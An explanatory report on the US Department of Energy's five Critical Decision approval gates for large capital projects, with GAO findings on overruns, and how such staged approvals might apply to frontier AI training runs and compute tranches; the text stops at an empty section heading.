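# The US Department of Energy's Critical Decision gates as a model for approving frontier AI training runs in stages

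## What DOE's gates control, and how a frontier model is trained

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) commits public money to its large construction and equipment projects through a series of approvals called the Critical Decision process. A project needs five approvals from the first statement of a need to the start of operations, and at each one a named official decides whether DOE will put in more resources. This is a form of staged authorisation, in which permission for a large undertaking comes in instalments that each depend on evidence from the stage before. A gate is a point where work may not move to the next stage until a named authority approves.

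Training a frontier AI model, one among the most capable of its time, now costs about as much as a large DOE project. The company that trains the model generally decides for itself when to start and how far to go. DOE's gates are one possible way to divide that decision into stages and have someone outside the project review each one.

### DOE as owner and builder

DOE dates from 1977, but it inherited laboratories, reactors and weapons plants from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the wartime organisation that built the first atomic bombs. It also inherited the way they were run. DOE owns the sites, and corporations or universities run them under contract, according to *Opportunity to Improve Management of Major System Acquisitions* (1996), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. In mid-1996 the department had about 12,500 federal employees and about 120,000 contract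 workers. A few years later, GAO's *Department of Energy* reported that DOE contracted out about 94 percent of its budget.

The contractors often build facilities that are the first of their kind. A nuclear physics accelerator in Virginia cost over $500 million. A South Carolina plant that turns high-level radioactive waste into a stable form cost over $4 billion, including support facilities. DOE spent more than $1.2 billion on design and close-out alone for a reactor to make tritium, an ingredient of nuclear weapons.

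Congress appropriates the money for such a project, often as a separate line in the budget, DOE decides when the project may move to the next stage, and the contractor designs and builds it. Congress can also stop a project that DOE wants to finish, as it did with the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas. DOE first estimated that the collider would cost $5.9 billion and later raised its estimate to $8.3 billion, while GAO's estimate exceeded $11 billion. Congress cut off the funds after DOE had spent over $2 billion.

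### Why DOE adopted the gates

The collider was an extreme case of a common pattern. From 1980 through 1996, GAO found, DOE conducted 80 projects in its largest category. It completed 15, most of them late and over budget, and terminated 31 after spending over $10 billion. Not every termination was a failure of management. Falling demand for enrichment, for example, led DOE to give up a uranium enrichment plant in Ohio after spending $2.8 billion on it. But GAO also blamed changing missions, year-by-year funding, poor incentives and a shortage of staff able to oversee the contractors. DOE's managers saw themselves as advocates for their projects, which matters for any system of gates because it gave them a reason to keep quiet about problems that might get a project cancelled.

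The National Research Council's *Improving Project Management in the Department of Energy* (1999), a study requested by Congress, reported that DOE projects took much longer and cost about 50 percent more than comparable ones elsewhere in government or in industry. This was partly because DOE often fixed a project's baseline (its promised scope, cost and schedule) with only 2 or 3 percent of the design done, before anyone knew what they were going to build. The study committee wanted 10 to 30 percent of the design completed first, and regular reviews by people with no stake in the project.

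DOE began its reforms in response that same year, according to *Status of Contract and Project Management Reforms*, a later GAO account. In October 2000 it issued Order 413.3, *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets*. The order replaced a 1997 notice on the procedures of the board that advises DOE's leadership on large acquisitions. It tied the Critical Decisions to a performance baseline against which DOE would judge the project, and it provided for external reviews in which a headquarters office, rather than the project, picks the reviewers.

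DOE has revised the order several times, and the current version, 413.3C, *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026), has been in force since 5 August 2026. It covers projects above $50 million, or above DOE's limit for minor construction if that is higher. For projects of $1 billion or more, the Deputy Secretary makes the decisions or delegates them. The five decisions approve, in order, the mission need (CD-0), the chosen alternative and its cost range (CD-1), the performance baseline (CD-2), the start of construction (CD-3) and the start of operations or completion of the project (CD-4).

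Each gate is "an authorization to increase the commitment of resources by DOE", and those resources are mostly money. According to *Critical decision overview*, a guide to the previous version of the order from Fermilab, one of DOE's accelerator laboratories, CD-1 makes a project eligible for design funds and CD-3 releases construction funds. DOE can therefore enforce a refusal without inspectors or fines, because the project has no money for the next stage.

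The gates are an owner's control over its own purchases, which makes them different from a licence. DOE does not apply the order to work it funds through grants and cooperative agreements, so a publicly funded project falls under the gates only if DOE is acquiring the asset. In the years when the process took shape, there was also usually no independent regulator that licensed DOE's facilities or inspected them for safety, according to GAO's *Major Management Challenges and Program Risks*.

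### How developers make a frontier model

Well before the run that produces the model, a developer's researchers train many small models to find which designs, data mixtures and training methods work best. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated for the research institute Epoch AI that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with roughly a tenth going to the final runs of released models. The share was 23 percent at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, on generating synthetic data and on models that the companies never released. Three companies make a small sample, and the figures measure spending, not computing operations. But if the pattern is general, a gate at the start of the final run comes after the developer has spent a large part of its research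 computing budget.

Developers do all this preparation because mistakes in the final run are expensive. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas as saying, "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing".

Small runs also let developers forecast large ones. Scaling laws are curves that relate a model's size, its data and the computation used to train it to its loss, a measure of the error in its predictions. A developer measures the loss of a series of small models and extends the curve to predict the loss of a much larger one. Before a run starts, a developer can therefore forecast the loss fairly well, but the model's abilities only roughly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, gives arithmetic as the standard example. Early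 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, and then performance jumped at a certain scale. Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, and that smoother measures would show steady progress. They may be right, but the answer to a sum is either correct or incorrect, and many dangerous tasks likewise either succeed or fail.

The next stage is pretraining, which takes weeks or months. Tens of thousands of chips or more process an enormous body of text and other data, adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so that it predicts the data better. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, because a developer could start later with better chips and methods.

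During pretraining, the software regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and whatever else the system needs to resume from that point. Engineers save them mainly because chips fail, and a crash would otherwise destroy weeks of work. But a checkpoint is also a working model, so staff can test it, stop the run, and resume later from the same place, losing little except time on the chips. DOE can't do the same with a half-built accelerator. The drawback is that tests of a checkpoint from the middle of a run will usually understate what the finished model can do, because the remaining training adds to it.

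After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes these later steps as using far less computation than pretraining. That was a fair description of the chatbots of 2023, but it has fit less well since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning. A frontier training run now has to include this phase, and its end is less definite than a building's completion date because a developer can return to the same pretrained model and train it further.

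The developer's staff use the model before outsiders do, at first to test it and soon for ordinary work such as writing code and running the next round of experiments. This internal use has no fixed length, and some models are never released. A developer can release a model as a service, which it can later withdraw, or publish the weights for download, which is irreversible.

### Training compute and the cost of a run

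Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Many published figures cover only the final pretraining run, so two numbers for the same model can differ because one of them includes reinforcement learning. The basic calculation is short:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × fraction of peak achieved × seconds

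An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A training run that used 100,000 of these chips for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 30 percent of their peak would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would take 216 million chip-hours and cost about $430 million at $2 per chip-hour, which is within the range of $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu assume.

The largest run with a public estimate is about twice that size. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4 at approximately 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and developers seldom publish these numbers, so the leading runs of late 2026 are probably a good deal bigger. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year and the cost of training grows 3.5-fold. Extrapolating those rates over seventeen months would bring a leading run to around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by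 December 2026, and would turn a $430 million run into one of about $2.5 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates for individual models, and the highest is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. If the higher figure is closer to correct, a single run would fall into the class of project that DOE reserves for its Deputy Secretary.

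The hardware is growing too. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100 chips. If the whole site worked on one job at the same 30 percent, it would finish the 90-day run above in six days and a run the size of Grok 4 in about thirteen. In practice, companies divide such sites among many jobs, and it is hard to keep so many chips busy on one job. Even so, a run that would have set a record in 2025 could take a couple of weeks in a data centre of this class, which takes about two years to build.

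Private companies pay for all this. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports plans for its own data centres. DOE owns both the site and whatever the contractor builds there, but for now the company that trains an AI model often doesn't own the machines. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

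### Run gates and release gates

A run gate is an approval a developer must have before a training run starts or continues. A release gate is an approval or review that comes before the developer gives the finished model to outsiders.

Reviewers at a release gate can test the actual model, which is a large advantage. But by then a thief could copy the weights, and the developer's staff may have been using the model for months. A model that stays inside the company never reaches a release gate. A run gate comes early enough to deal with these risks, but its reviewers have less evidence. Before the run they have small models and a scaling forecast. Partway through they have checkpoints, and an authority could then approve the computation in shares, or compute tranches, much as DOE releases money.

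The run gate corresponds only loosely to CD-3, the start of construction, and the release gate only loosely to CD-4, the start of operations. In its 2000 order, the U.S. Department of Energy defined capital assets as land, structures, equipment and information technology with a useful life of two years or more. It excluded intangible assets such as knowledge gained from research, and said that basic research and operations are not projects. A finished model might count as a capital asset, since software counts as information technology. But under these definitions the data centre is the capital project and a training run happens inside it after CD-4, so gating runs would apply a procedure for building a facility to one use of that facility.

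The other difficulty is that a government that wanted to gate a private company's training run would start without DOE's advantages. DOE can withhold the money, its contracts require the builder to hand over documents, and it owns the asset at the end. Some of DOE's rules seem able to work without these advantages. For example, DOE insists in its 2026 order that a project's owner should never be the only one to estimate its cost, and that the second estimator should come from outside the line manager's chain of command. Nothing in that rule requires the government to own the project. For AI training, the question is which parts of the process depend on DOE owning and paying for what it approves, and whether the other parts would be enough to stop a run.

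## The five Critical Decisions, step by step

A DOE official makes each Critical Decision after reviewers give their advice. Many smaller projects have few reviewers from outside their own part of the department. The project's money also depends on Congress. People often overlook Congress's role and overstate the reviewers' power when they describe a Critical Decision as DOE releasing the next instalment of money once outside reviewers have passed the project.

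Under the Department of Energy's order *Budget Planning, Formulation, Execution, and Departmental Performance Management* (2026), the White House budget office apportions the funds that Congress has appropriated, the Treasury issues a warrant, and DOE's chief financial officer allots the money to the program offices, which run the department's science, weapons, cleanup and other work. The program office then commits the money to the contractor. Depending on the gate, a Critical Decision lets the program office request money or spend money it has already received. Even after DOE approves construction, nobody can build until Congress provides the money. If Congress provides construction money early, DOE has to hold it until it has approved both CD-2 and CD-3, apart from some advance purchases.

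The order applies to contractors through their contracts. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, for example, lists Order 413.3C with the date 18 August 2026, thirteen days after DOE approved the order. The version in a contract stays in force until the contract is changed.

An invented project shows how the gates work under the rules that the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) set in August 2026. A national laboratory wants to study how batteries change while they are running, and it ends up building a $1.2 billion X-ray source. The project has no nuclear hazards, which would require more safety documents, and DOE has granted it no exemptions. Its costs and dates are fictional.

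### Who decides and who reviews

A project's estimated total cost determines who approves it. The head of the program office approves projects above $50 million and below $300 million, an Under Secretary approves those from $300 million up to $1 billion, and the Deputy Secretary approves anything larger. Each of them can delegate this authority, and for projects below $300 million DOE can delegate it to the contractor that runs the laboratory.

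These limits have risen over the years. In the Department of Energy's *Page Change to DOE O 413.3B, Program and Project Management* (2016), the three tiers began at $10 million, $100 million and $750 million. GAO's *DOE Project Streamlining* shows roughly how many projects fall into each tier now. In January 2026, DOE had 80 active projects at the laboratories and weapons sites that contractors run for it. Of these, 41 were estimated to cost $300 million or less and 25 between $300 million and $1 billion, which leaves 14 for the Deputy Secretary.

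The Office of Project Management, a headquarters office separate from the program offices, does most of the independent checking. It conducts external independent reviews with experts hired from outside DOE. It also produces independent cost estimates, in which a separate team calculates the cost from scratch using the same technical and procurement information as the project team. Early in a project, it may instead do an independent cost review, which only checks the method and assumptions behind the existing estimate.

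Two internal bodies then consider the larger projects. The Project Management Risk Committee consists of federal officials, many from the offices that oversee projects for the various programs. It tries to agree on a recommendation, and its minutes record any dissenting votes. The more senior Energy Systems Acquisition Advisory Board, whose members include the Under Secretaries, the general counsel and the chief financial officer, votes on what to recommend for projects of $1 billion or more. The Deputy Secretary chairs the board and then decides whether to take its advice. For a smaller project, the deciding official appoints and chairs a similar board, with at least one member from an office that the official does not run.

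So DOE itself approves even the billion-dollar projects it wants to build. The system depends on separate reporting lines within the department, outside experts whom a DOE office selects and pays, and Congress.

| Estimated total cost | Who decides | Who reviews the baseline at CD-2 | Independent cost estimate at CD-2 and CD-3 | Risk committee review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million to $100 million | Head of program office | The program's own project support office | Not required | Only on request |
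| $100 million to $300 million | Head of program office | The program's own project support office | Required | Only on request |
| $300 million to $1 billion | Under Secretary | Office of Project Management, with outside experts | Required | From CD-1 onwards |
| $1 billion or more | Deputy Secretary | Office of Project Management, with outside experts | Required | From CD-0 onwards |

### CD-0: approving a need

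A project begins when a program office finds a gap between what it can do now and what its plans require. The office describes the gap in a mission need statement, which can't specify a particular design, so that the office can still consider a range of solutions. The laboratory in the example therefore can't ask for an X-ray source, but it can explain that researchers need to follow atoms inside a working battery, that existing instruments are too slow, and that no rearrangement of staff or machine time would help. DOE approves a need only if meeting it takes new equipment, a new building or some other physical asset.

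The office also supplies a rough cost range. Under DOE's definition of such an estimate, the actual cost can typically fall anywhere from 25 percent below the figure to 75 percent above it, so an estimate of $1 billion means $750 million to $1.75 billion. That range is too wide for a budget, but DOE needs some figure to choose the approval tier. Most of the range lies above $1 billion, so the X-ray source goes to the Deputy Secretary for approval.

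A project in the top tier gets several reviews even at this early stage. The program office must check whether the need is real. The Office of Project Management has 25 days to examine the need statement and also reviews the basis of the cost range. The risk committee and the advisory board then make recommendations.

CD-0 formally creates the project. The laboratory can work on concepts using its ordinary operating funds, and the program office can request money for the design. The project must also start reporting to headquarters every month.

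### CD-1: choosing an alternative

After CD-0, the program office compares ways of meeting the need. This analysis of alternatives must be independent of the contractor that would manage or carry out the construction and might gain from a bigger project. In the example, the office considers building a new X-ray source, upgrading an old one, and developing a different kind of instrument. It recommends the new source because an upgrade would close the old machine to its users for several years.

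The project team prepares a conceptual design of the new source, and people from outside the project review it. The other CD-1 documents include a preliminary management plan, a contracting strategy, an initial risk assessment and a strategy for environmental permits. DOE also appoints a federal project director, who will answer for the project's cost and results. Because the project will cost more than $300 million, the Office of Project Management can choose whether to review the cost range, make its own estimate or do both.

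Projects in the top tier, and smaller ones that are the first of their kind, also have to show that their critical technologies are mature enough. DOE measures maturity in technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that many US agencies use. The scale runs from level 1, where someone has observed a basic scientific principle, to level 9, where the complete system has worked in normal operation. CD-1 requires at least level 4, where the basic components work together in a laboratory, and CD-2 requires at least level 7, where a full-scale prototype works in conditions close to the real ones. A team from outside the project determines the level.

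Suppose the X-ray source depends on a new type of superconducting magnet. By CD-1, a small version must work on a laboratory bench. By CD-2, the team must have run a full-size magnet at the temperatures and currents planned for the machine. DOE can still approve CD-2 with a less mature magnet, but the approving official has to justify that to the advisory board.

The Deputy Secretary approves the new source with a cost range of $950 million to $1.3 billion, and the laboratory can start spending design money. The range isn't yet a commitment. If the estimate later rises above it, the team must tell the approving official, but the project can continue. If the top of the range grows by more than 50 percent, in this case to above $1.95 billion, DOE must reconsider its choice of alternative and approve a revised CD-1, for either the same solution or a different one.

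This rule is sensible because a change in price can change which option is best. An upgrade that looked like a poor bargain beside a $1.3 billion machine might look attractive beside one that costs $2 billion. But 50 percent is a high threshold, and the project could proceed at $1.9 billion without anyone having to repeat the comparison.

### CD-2: fixing the baseline

At CD-2, DOE commits to the project's performance baseline, which sets the scope, cost, schedule and minimum performance of the finished asset. The X-ray source gets a baseline of $1.2 billion and a completion date of September 2036. Its minimum performance is a beam of a stated brightness and eight working instruments. DOE describes the baseline as its commitment to Congress, a status that earlier cost estimates don't have.

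The $1.2 billion includes contingency, a reserve for risks that may or may not materialise. Federal staff, not the contractor, control it. For a project without nuclear hazards, the design has to be mature enough to support a baseline with 70 to 90 percent confidence, and the reserve should reflect a confidence level in the same range. Confidence is the estimated chance that the project will stay within its baseline. In 2016 the minimum for the design was 80 percent. At 70 percent, DOE should expect about three in ten projects to miss their baselines even if all the estimates are sound. A lower confidence level also means a smaller reserve, which lowers the cost promised at approval.

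The project now faces its most demanding review. According to the Department of Energy's *Project Reviews for Capital Asset Projects* (2018), an analyst from the Office of Project Management leads a team of federal and contract experts who have no connection with the project. They check whether the cost and schedule rest on sound assumptions, whether the design is mature enough and whether the project team has the right people. They sort the problems they find by seriousness, and the office won't validate the baseline until the project has satisfactorily addressed all the major ones. DOE can't include a project of $300 million or more in its annual budget without that validation. The office therefore nearly has a veto, though the Deputy Secretary still formally makes the decision.

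Since 2011, according to GAO, Congress has barred DOE, through the annual appropriations acts, from using funds to approve CD-2 or CD-3 for a project above $100 million without an independent cost estimate. DOE can't remove this requirement by rewriting its own order, which is how it raised the threshold for an external review of the baseline from $100 million to $300 million in August 2026.

Once DOE has approved CD-2, it can ask Congress for construction money. Federal budgets take a long time to prepare, so the approving official can let a project submit its request before CD-2. The top of the CD-1 range, which would be $1.3 billion for the X-ray source, then serves as a temporary baseline, and the final baseline can't exceed it. DOE normally has to reach CD-2 within two years of sending the request to Congress. If it misses that deadline, the Deputy Secretary must approve any further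 request for construction money after the advisory board has considered it.

### CD-3: starting construction

CD-3 allows the contractor to build. Before approval, the team must finish the final design, have it reviewed by outsiders, update the project plans, and prepare a safety plan for the construction workers. If the project needs a full environmental impact statement, DOE must also have issued its formal decision on that statement.

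Because the X-ray source costs more than $1 billion, the Office of Project Management carries out a second external review to see whether the team is ready to build. A smaller project gets an internal review at this point, and the approving official can waive it. The office also makes another independent cost estimate. If the team has significantly changed the new magnets since CD-2, it may have to reassess their readiness.

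The Deputy Secretary approves CD-3 in 2032. DOE may now commit all the money needed to finish the project, within the baseline and the funds Congress has provided. By this point the laboratory has spent perhaps $150 million on designs and prototypes, and stopping before CD-3 would have cost DOE little more than that.

Construction should ideally take no more than four years from CD-3, but that is a long time without another gate, so DOE relies on monitoring. Every month the project director, the program office and the Office of Project Management each assess the project. The Office of Project Management rates it green, yellow or red for its risk of missing its baseline, and sends the results to the Deputy Secretary. The approving official or a delegate holds a review every quarter. For projects of $300 million or more, experts with no stake in the project visit at least once a year to review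 its technical work, management and costs.

The monthly reports use a method called earned value, which compares what the completed work was budgeted to cost with what it did cost. If the contractor has spent $480 million on work budgeted at $400 million, the project is running 20 percent over budget. Comparing only actual and planned spending to date could miss this, because a project that is both late and over budget may have spent about as much as planned.

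### When a project can't meet its baseline

In 2034 the contractor digging the tunnel for the X-ray source hits groundwater that the surveys missed. The repairs use up the contingency. The project director now expects the machine to cost $1.5 billion and to be ready in March 2038, eighteen months late.

DOE calls this a baseline deviation, which occurs when a project can no longer meet its approved cost, completion date, scope or performance. A project can't avoid one by moving work elsewhere, so if the laboratory saved money by building six instruments and leaving the other two for a later project, that would also be a deviation. The project director has to warn management promptly once a deviation looks likely.

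DOE must then either terminate the project or set a new baseline. To inform the choice, the program office must commission an independent analysis of what went wrong and draw up a plan to correct it. The Office of Project Management validates the proposed baseline and checks whether the project has dealt with the causes. The risk committee and advisory board also give their views.

Larger increases need approval from more senior officials. The Deputy Secretary must approve an increase of more than $250 million or 50 percent of the original baseline, whichever is less, and any change that affects whether the project can still meet its mission need. The limit for the X-ray source is $250 million, so an increase of $300 million goes to the Deputy Secretary, while an Under Secretary could have approved $200 million. For a project with a $400 million baseline, the limit would be $200 million.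 Increases count cumulatively, so a project can't stay under the limit by splitting a large increase into smaller requests.

Congress also learns of some overruns outside the usual budget cycle, because the Department of Energy's budget order requires it to notify the appropriations committees whenever a law requires it to report a cost overrun. According to GAO, certain projects of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE that maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, face additional reporting rules if they will exceed their cost baselines by 25 percent or more. Congress would in any case have to provide the extra $300 million for the X-ray source, which gives it another chance to say no.

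By 2034, though, DOE has spent $800 million and needs another $700 million to finish. The $800 million is gone either way, so DOE should compare the remaining $700 million with the value of a working machine. If the machine was worth building for $1.2 billion, it is probably worth finishing for $700 million. The rule ensures that a named official has to make the choice and see an account of the causes, but stopping still becomes less attractive the more DOE has built. The rules on deviations also don't require construction to stop while officials decide.

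The Deputy Secretary approves a new baseline of $1.5 billion. Cancelling the project would have required a written notice giving the reasons, the money spent, the cost of stopping and the effect on the original need. DOE makes some allowance for causes outside its control. If Congress cuts a project's funding, for instance, DOE can treat the result as a directed change, which excuses the project from the usual expectation of finishing within its original baseline.

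### CD-4: accepting the finished asset

At CD-4, DOE accepts that the project is complete and ready to operate. The federal project director verifies that the asset meets the minimum performance in the baseline, and the team sets out how it will hand the asset over to its operators. The X-ray source reaches its minimum brightness in early 2038 with eight working instruments. Its designers hope to triple the brightness eventually, but approval doesn't require this, because a complex facility may take years to reach its full capability.

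The approval document records the final cost, date and performance, and compares them with both the original and latest baselines. The X-ray source finishes at $1.48 billion, which is within its revised baseline, but the document must also show that DOE first promised it for $1.2 billion. A new baseline therefore gives the project a target it can meet, while the old one stays on record.

For a project without nuclear hazards, CD-4 brings less outside scrutiny than CD-2 or CD-3. The risk committee and the advisory board still consider a project of this size, but the order requires no external independent review or new cost estimate. People can move into a building and use it for its intended purpose before CD-4 formally completes the project, which DOE calls beneficial occupancy. DOE can also split the decision, approving occupancy as CD-4A and the start of operations later.

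Within 90 days of CD-4, the team has to submit an initial closeout report and record any new lessons for other projects.

### Merging, splitting and starting early

DOE expects its managers to adapt the sequence to each project, because the full version would be excessive for a warehouse. This tailoring can mean simplifying documents, combining reviews or merging gates. For a road or an office building, DOE can approve CD-1, CD-2 and CD-3 together if studying more alternatives would gain nothing, everyone understands the requirements and the team can already set a firm baseline. The team has to explain its approach in advance, and the approving official has to agree. Tailoring isn't supposed to remove a requirement, and it doesn't apply to nuclear safety.

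DOE also encourages managers to divide large projects into smaller ones that are each useful on their own, because a shorter and simpler project is more likely to meet its baseline. The parts can share CD-0 and CD-1, but each needs its own CD-2. From then on, the cost of each part determines who approves it. If DOE divided the X-ray source into five projects of $240 million, the head of the program office could take the remaining decisions on all five. The five projects would probably also avoid the external baseline review that a single $1.2 billion project has to pass. A cost threshold is easy to administer, but it gives managers an incentive to divide projects. The Deputy Secretary can reclaim the decisions on any project, but would first have to notice that this was necessary.

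A program office with a good record can make many of the decisions and run many of the reviews itself. To qualify for this exemption, it needs more than five active projects that have passed CD-2, and 90 percent of the projects it completed over a three-year period must have finished no more than 10 percent over their original cost and schedule. If the Deputy Secretary agrees, the head of the office makes the Critical Decisions, and its own staff do most of the work of the Office of Project Management. The office still has to report on its projects and get independent checks of their cost. The Deputy Secretary must withdraw the exemption if the office no longer qualifies. GAO reports that the Office of Science, which would normally build something like the X-ray source, has been largely exempt since 2011 but says it still follows the order's main principles.

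Some work has to start before CD-3. The superconducting magnets might take three years to arrive, and if the laboratory ordered them only after CD-3, it could have a finished tunnel and no magnets to install. DOE can therefore approve long-lead procurement, the early purchase of items that take a long time to deliver, as CD-3A, even before CD-2 if the budget provides the money. The design could still change and leave DOE with the wrong magnets, so the project director has to consider how mature the design is. DOE accepts this risk because the time saved may be worth more. According to GAO, two laboratories had this approval in January 2026 for projects without a final baseline. One was a utilities upgrade at Argonne in Illinois, with an estimated cost of $173 million to $291 million, and the other was a smaller infrastructure project at Princeton.

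The 2026 order also provides for CD-3X, which goes further by allowing permanent construction, such as pouring concrete and putting up structural steel, before CD-3. The design has to meet thresholds for maturity and risk, but the order gives no figures for them. Either the approving official or DOE's local field office can agree to it. DOE's 2016 description of the process included no such step, and early site work then meant things like surveys, site preparation and fences.

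For appropriations law purposes, the department treats CD-3A and CD-3X as separate from CD-2 and CD-3, although their costs still count towards the project's total. On that reading, the ban on approving CD-2 or CD-3 without an independent cost estimate would not apply to the early work. CD-3X could save months on a project whose design is nearly finished, but it also weakens CD-3 as a gate, because an official who refused to approve construction might have to abandon a building already under construction.

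## How well the gates have controlled DOE projects

DOE wants every project to finish within the cost, schedule and scope it approved at CD-2. Most large projects at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, are failing to. The Office of Science has a much better record, but it is largely exempt from the order, so it is hard to tell how much the gates achieve.

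### Overruns on nuclear weapons projects

GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) covers 28 NNSA projects that would each cost $100 million or more. Sixteen of them had approved baselines. NNSA combines CD-2 and CD-3 into one decision, so all sixteen also had permission to build. The report compares each project's June 2025 estimate with its original baseline, so overruns count even if NNSA later revised the baseline. The sixteen projects were a combined $4.8 billion over budget and 30 years late, up from $2.1 billion and 9 years in 2023.

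Two buildings of the Uranium Processing Facility, at the Y-12 weapons site in Tennessee, account for almost 80 percent of the extra cost and about 40 percent of the delay. The 30-year total adds up the delays of individual projects, so it counts the two buildings' six-year delay twice, even though they are on much the same schedule. The group of projects also changed between 2023 and 2025 as some finished and others joined. The sixteen original baselines total $14.2 billion, so the combined overrun is 34 percent, or 12 percent without the two uranium buildings.

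That number is less alarming, but the problem extends beyond one facility. Ten of the sixteen projects had overrun their original cost, nine of them by more than 20 percent.

| Project | Original baseline, $ million | Increase, $ million | Increase | Delay, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium Processing Facility, main building | 4,732 | 2,718 | 57% | 73 |
| Uranium Processing Facility, salvage building | 1,180 | 1,070 | 91% | 73 |
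| X-ray equipment for plutonium experiments | 1,800 | 391 | 22% | 32 |
| Underground laboratory for the same experiments | 560 | 270 | 48% | 35 |
| Calciner (uranium processing equipment) | 108 | 105 | 97% | 51 |
| West End Protected Area Reduction | 160 | 105 | 66% | 33 |
| High Explosives Science and Engineering Facility | 228 | 72 | 32% | 12 |
| Uranium Processing Facility, support buildings | 140 | 42 | 30% | 2 early |
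| Electrorefining (uranium purification) | 101 | 38 | 38% | 35 |
| Technical Area-55 Reinvestment, Phase III | 236 | 12 | 5% | 17 |

Officially, the other six projects still matched their baselines, but NNSA was reviewing the estimates for three of them, and performance reporting had only just begun for the other three.

NNSA officials mostly blamed the contractors that run the sites, the vendors those contractors oversee, and rising prices. At the uranium facility, the contractor forecast costs poorly, replanned so often that it obscured how the work was going, and left incentives and penalties out of important subcontracts. In its own analysis, NNSA also attributed the late warning to poor oversight and unreliable data, according to GAO. NNSA had identified the causes by January 2023, but DOE didn't approve the new baseline of $10.35 billion for the whole facility until December 2024, according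 to a separate GAO review. DOE's monitoring during construction didn't work well because the contractor's figures were so poor.

Some of the other overruns came from errors in the baselines approved at CD-2. The underground laboratory started with inaccurate estimates for materials and subcontracts, and the baseline for the X-ray equipment left out work that later proved necessary. The CD-2 review is supposed to catch such errors. Both projects were also large enough that the law required an independent cost estimate.

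These figures exclude cost growth before CD-2. A lithium plant at Y-12 had a preliminary range of $871 million to $1.5 billion, and officials now think it could cost more than $6 billion. A plant at Savannah River in South Carolina, which will make plutonium cores for weapons, had a range of $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion and could now cost $25 billion. The early gates have arguably worked here, since DOE learned of the higher price before promising Congress a lower one. NNSA plans to shrink the lithium project, but it has relaxed the gate for the plutonium plant. Under a plan from October 2024, the plutonium project can set its baseline with 60 percent of the design complete instead of 90 percent, and can start construction before it has a baseline.

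### Cleanup projects that started with a solution

At CD-0, DOE is supposed to approve a need without choosing a solution. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reviewed 21 mission need statements covering 24 large projects at DOE's cleanup office and found that 11 of the statements named a particular solution, against DOE's rules. Two analysts read the statements separately, and a third settled their disagreements. Another ten projects had no mission need statement because DOE had used other documents to approve the need.

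At Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State, one mission need statement said that a particular waste treatment system "must be built". Because CD-0 had approved a facility, the choice at CD-1 was only between versions of it, and the later analysis of alternatives did not consider options other than building one. In 2017 a peer review concluded that the project would exceed its cost and schedule estimates by at least half, and DOE told the contractor to find another approach.

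The analysts noticed that the mission need statement for a project at an underground waste repository in New Mexico allowed only one solution, a new ventilation system, so they added other options. One that used the existing infrastructure scored higher, but DOE chose the new system. Officials were under pressure to reopen the repository, which had closed after a radiological accident in 2014.

The Hanford project is a good reason to doubt some officials' claim to GAO that naming a solution early does no harm because later steps consider the alternatives. Officials had a stronger case for naming one early at Savannah River, where DOE was building more copies of a waste disposal unit and had already checked that the design was still the best option. In other cases, agreements with regulators had settled the solution before the project began, but those agreements can change. In 2025, after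 DOE had spent years and billions of dollars on a plan to turn Hanford's less radioactive tank waste into glass, its regulators agreed to let it mix some of the waste into grout, a cheaper cement-like material.

GAO recommended that experts from outside DOE review the need for a project before DOE agrees on a solution with regulators, and DOE accepted the recommendation. GAO didn't compare how projects that named a solution later performed with how those that left it open did, so its evidence of harm consists of individual cases. Still, the same problem could easily arise with AI if a developer first sought approval just before its final training run, after it had chosen the design.

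### The Office of Science

In 2008, GAO found that the Office of Science kept most of its projects within budget and on schedule, which it attributed partly to frequent peer reviews by outside experts. GAO removed the office from its list of high-risk government programs in January 2009. NNSA and the cleanup office are still on the list.

The laboratories that the office oversees had 38 active projects in January 2026, with a combined estimated cost of $12.1 billion to $16.6 billion. GAO's 2026 account gives no completion rate for them. NNSA has an internal target much like the 90 percent test for exempt offices, but it covers only cost. NNSA is far from meeting that target, since nine of its sixteen projects are already more than 20 percent over on cost.

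The office improved before it received its exemption, and its staff say they still follow the order's main principles, so its record doesn't show that DOE projects do better without the gates. Its projects are also smaller. At the high end of the estimates, they average about $440 million each, compared with more than $1.1 billion at NNSA, where many projects also have to handle plutonium or enriched uranium. The office's record suggests that frequent expert review matters more than having headquarters sign every approval, but easier projects or better managers could also explain some or all of its results.

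### Stopping a project after construction begins

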